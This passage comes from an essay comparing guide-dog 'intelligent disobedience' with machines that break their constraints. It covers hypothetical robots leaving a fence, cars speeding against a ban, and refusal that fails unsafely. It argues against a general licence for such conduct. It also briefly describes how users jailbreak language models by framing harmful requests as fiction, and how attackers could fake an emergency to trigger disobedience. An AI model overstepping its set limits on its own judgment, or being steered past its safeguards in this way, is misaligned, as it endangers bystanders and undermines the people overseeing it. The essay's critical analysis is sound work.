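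But several of the reasons that justify a guide dog's disobedience are much weaker here. The dog protects the person who gave the command, while a car that breaks the speed limit for its passenger mainly endangers people outside the car, who have not agreed to the risk. The robot at the fence may also have less information than the person who put it there, since it can detect the fire but perhaps not the gas main or the school on the other side. And breaking out is seldom the mildest response, since the robot could sound an alarm first.

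The threshold changes too. A guide dog's false refusal at a kerb causes only a short wait, but a robot that wrongly carries explosives into a street could do as much harm as the fire it was trying to prevent. If the two harms are equal (C = H), the threshold is 50 percent, about 500 times the dog's.

Refusal isn't always safe. A guide that stops in the middle of a road leaves its handler in front of the traffic, and a surgical robot that freezes halfway through a stitch may do harm. Designers who rely on refusal need to make sure the machine can stop safely. One reason the dog's case is so easy is that stopping at a kerb is safe.

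Responsibility is also harder to assign when a machine breaks a constraint. A car might mistake a sleeping passenger for a dying one, speed, and hit a cyclist, even though the passenger never asked it to speed and the manufacturer had prohibited speeding. Mirsky cites Rachum-Twaig and Somech, who argue that accountability rules written for people will not be enough for such cases. Until better rules exist, designers can at least keep responsibility clear by writing the exceptions themselves.

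Manipulation is the strongest reason against a general licence to break constraints. Mirsky notes that users already get language models past their safety rules by presenting harmful requests as hypothetical scenarios or fiction. If a machine may set its safeguards aside when it judges that the situation demands it, an attacker only has to make the situation appear to demand it. She suggests a second layer of protection for the disobedience mechanism, but an attacker could try to fool that layer too.

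People can also trick a machine into refusing an order, but they gain much less than by tricking it into taking action. A prankster who holds up a life-size picture of a car might keep a guide robot at the kerb and make its handler late. A thief who convinces the warehouse robot that there is a fire could get it to bring the explosives out to him.

The case for extending the dog's licence to level 4 is therefore weak, except where designers have specified the emergency and tested the response. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft the company published in September 2026 for its own models, is stricter and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under that rule, a warehouse robot could call for help and refuse to carry explosives towards a fire, but it would have to stay inside the fence.
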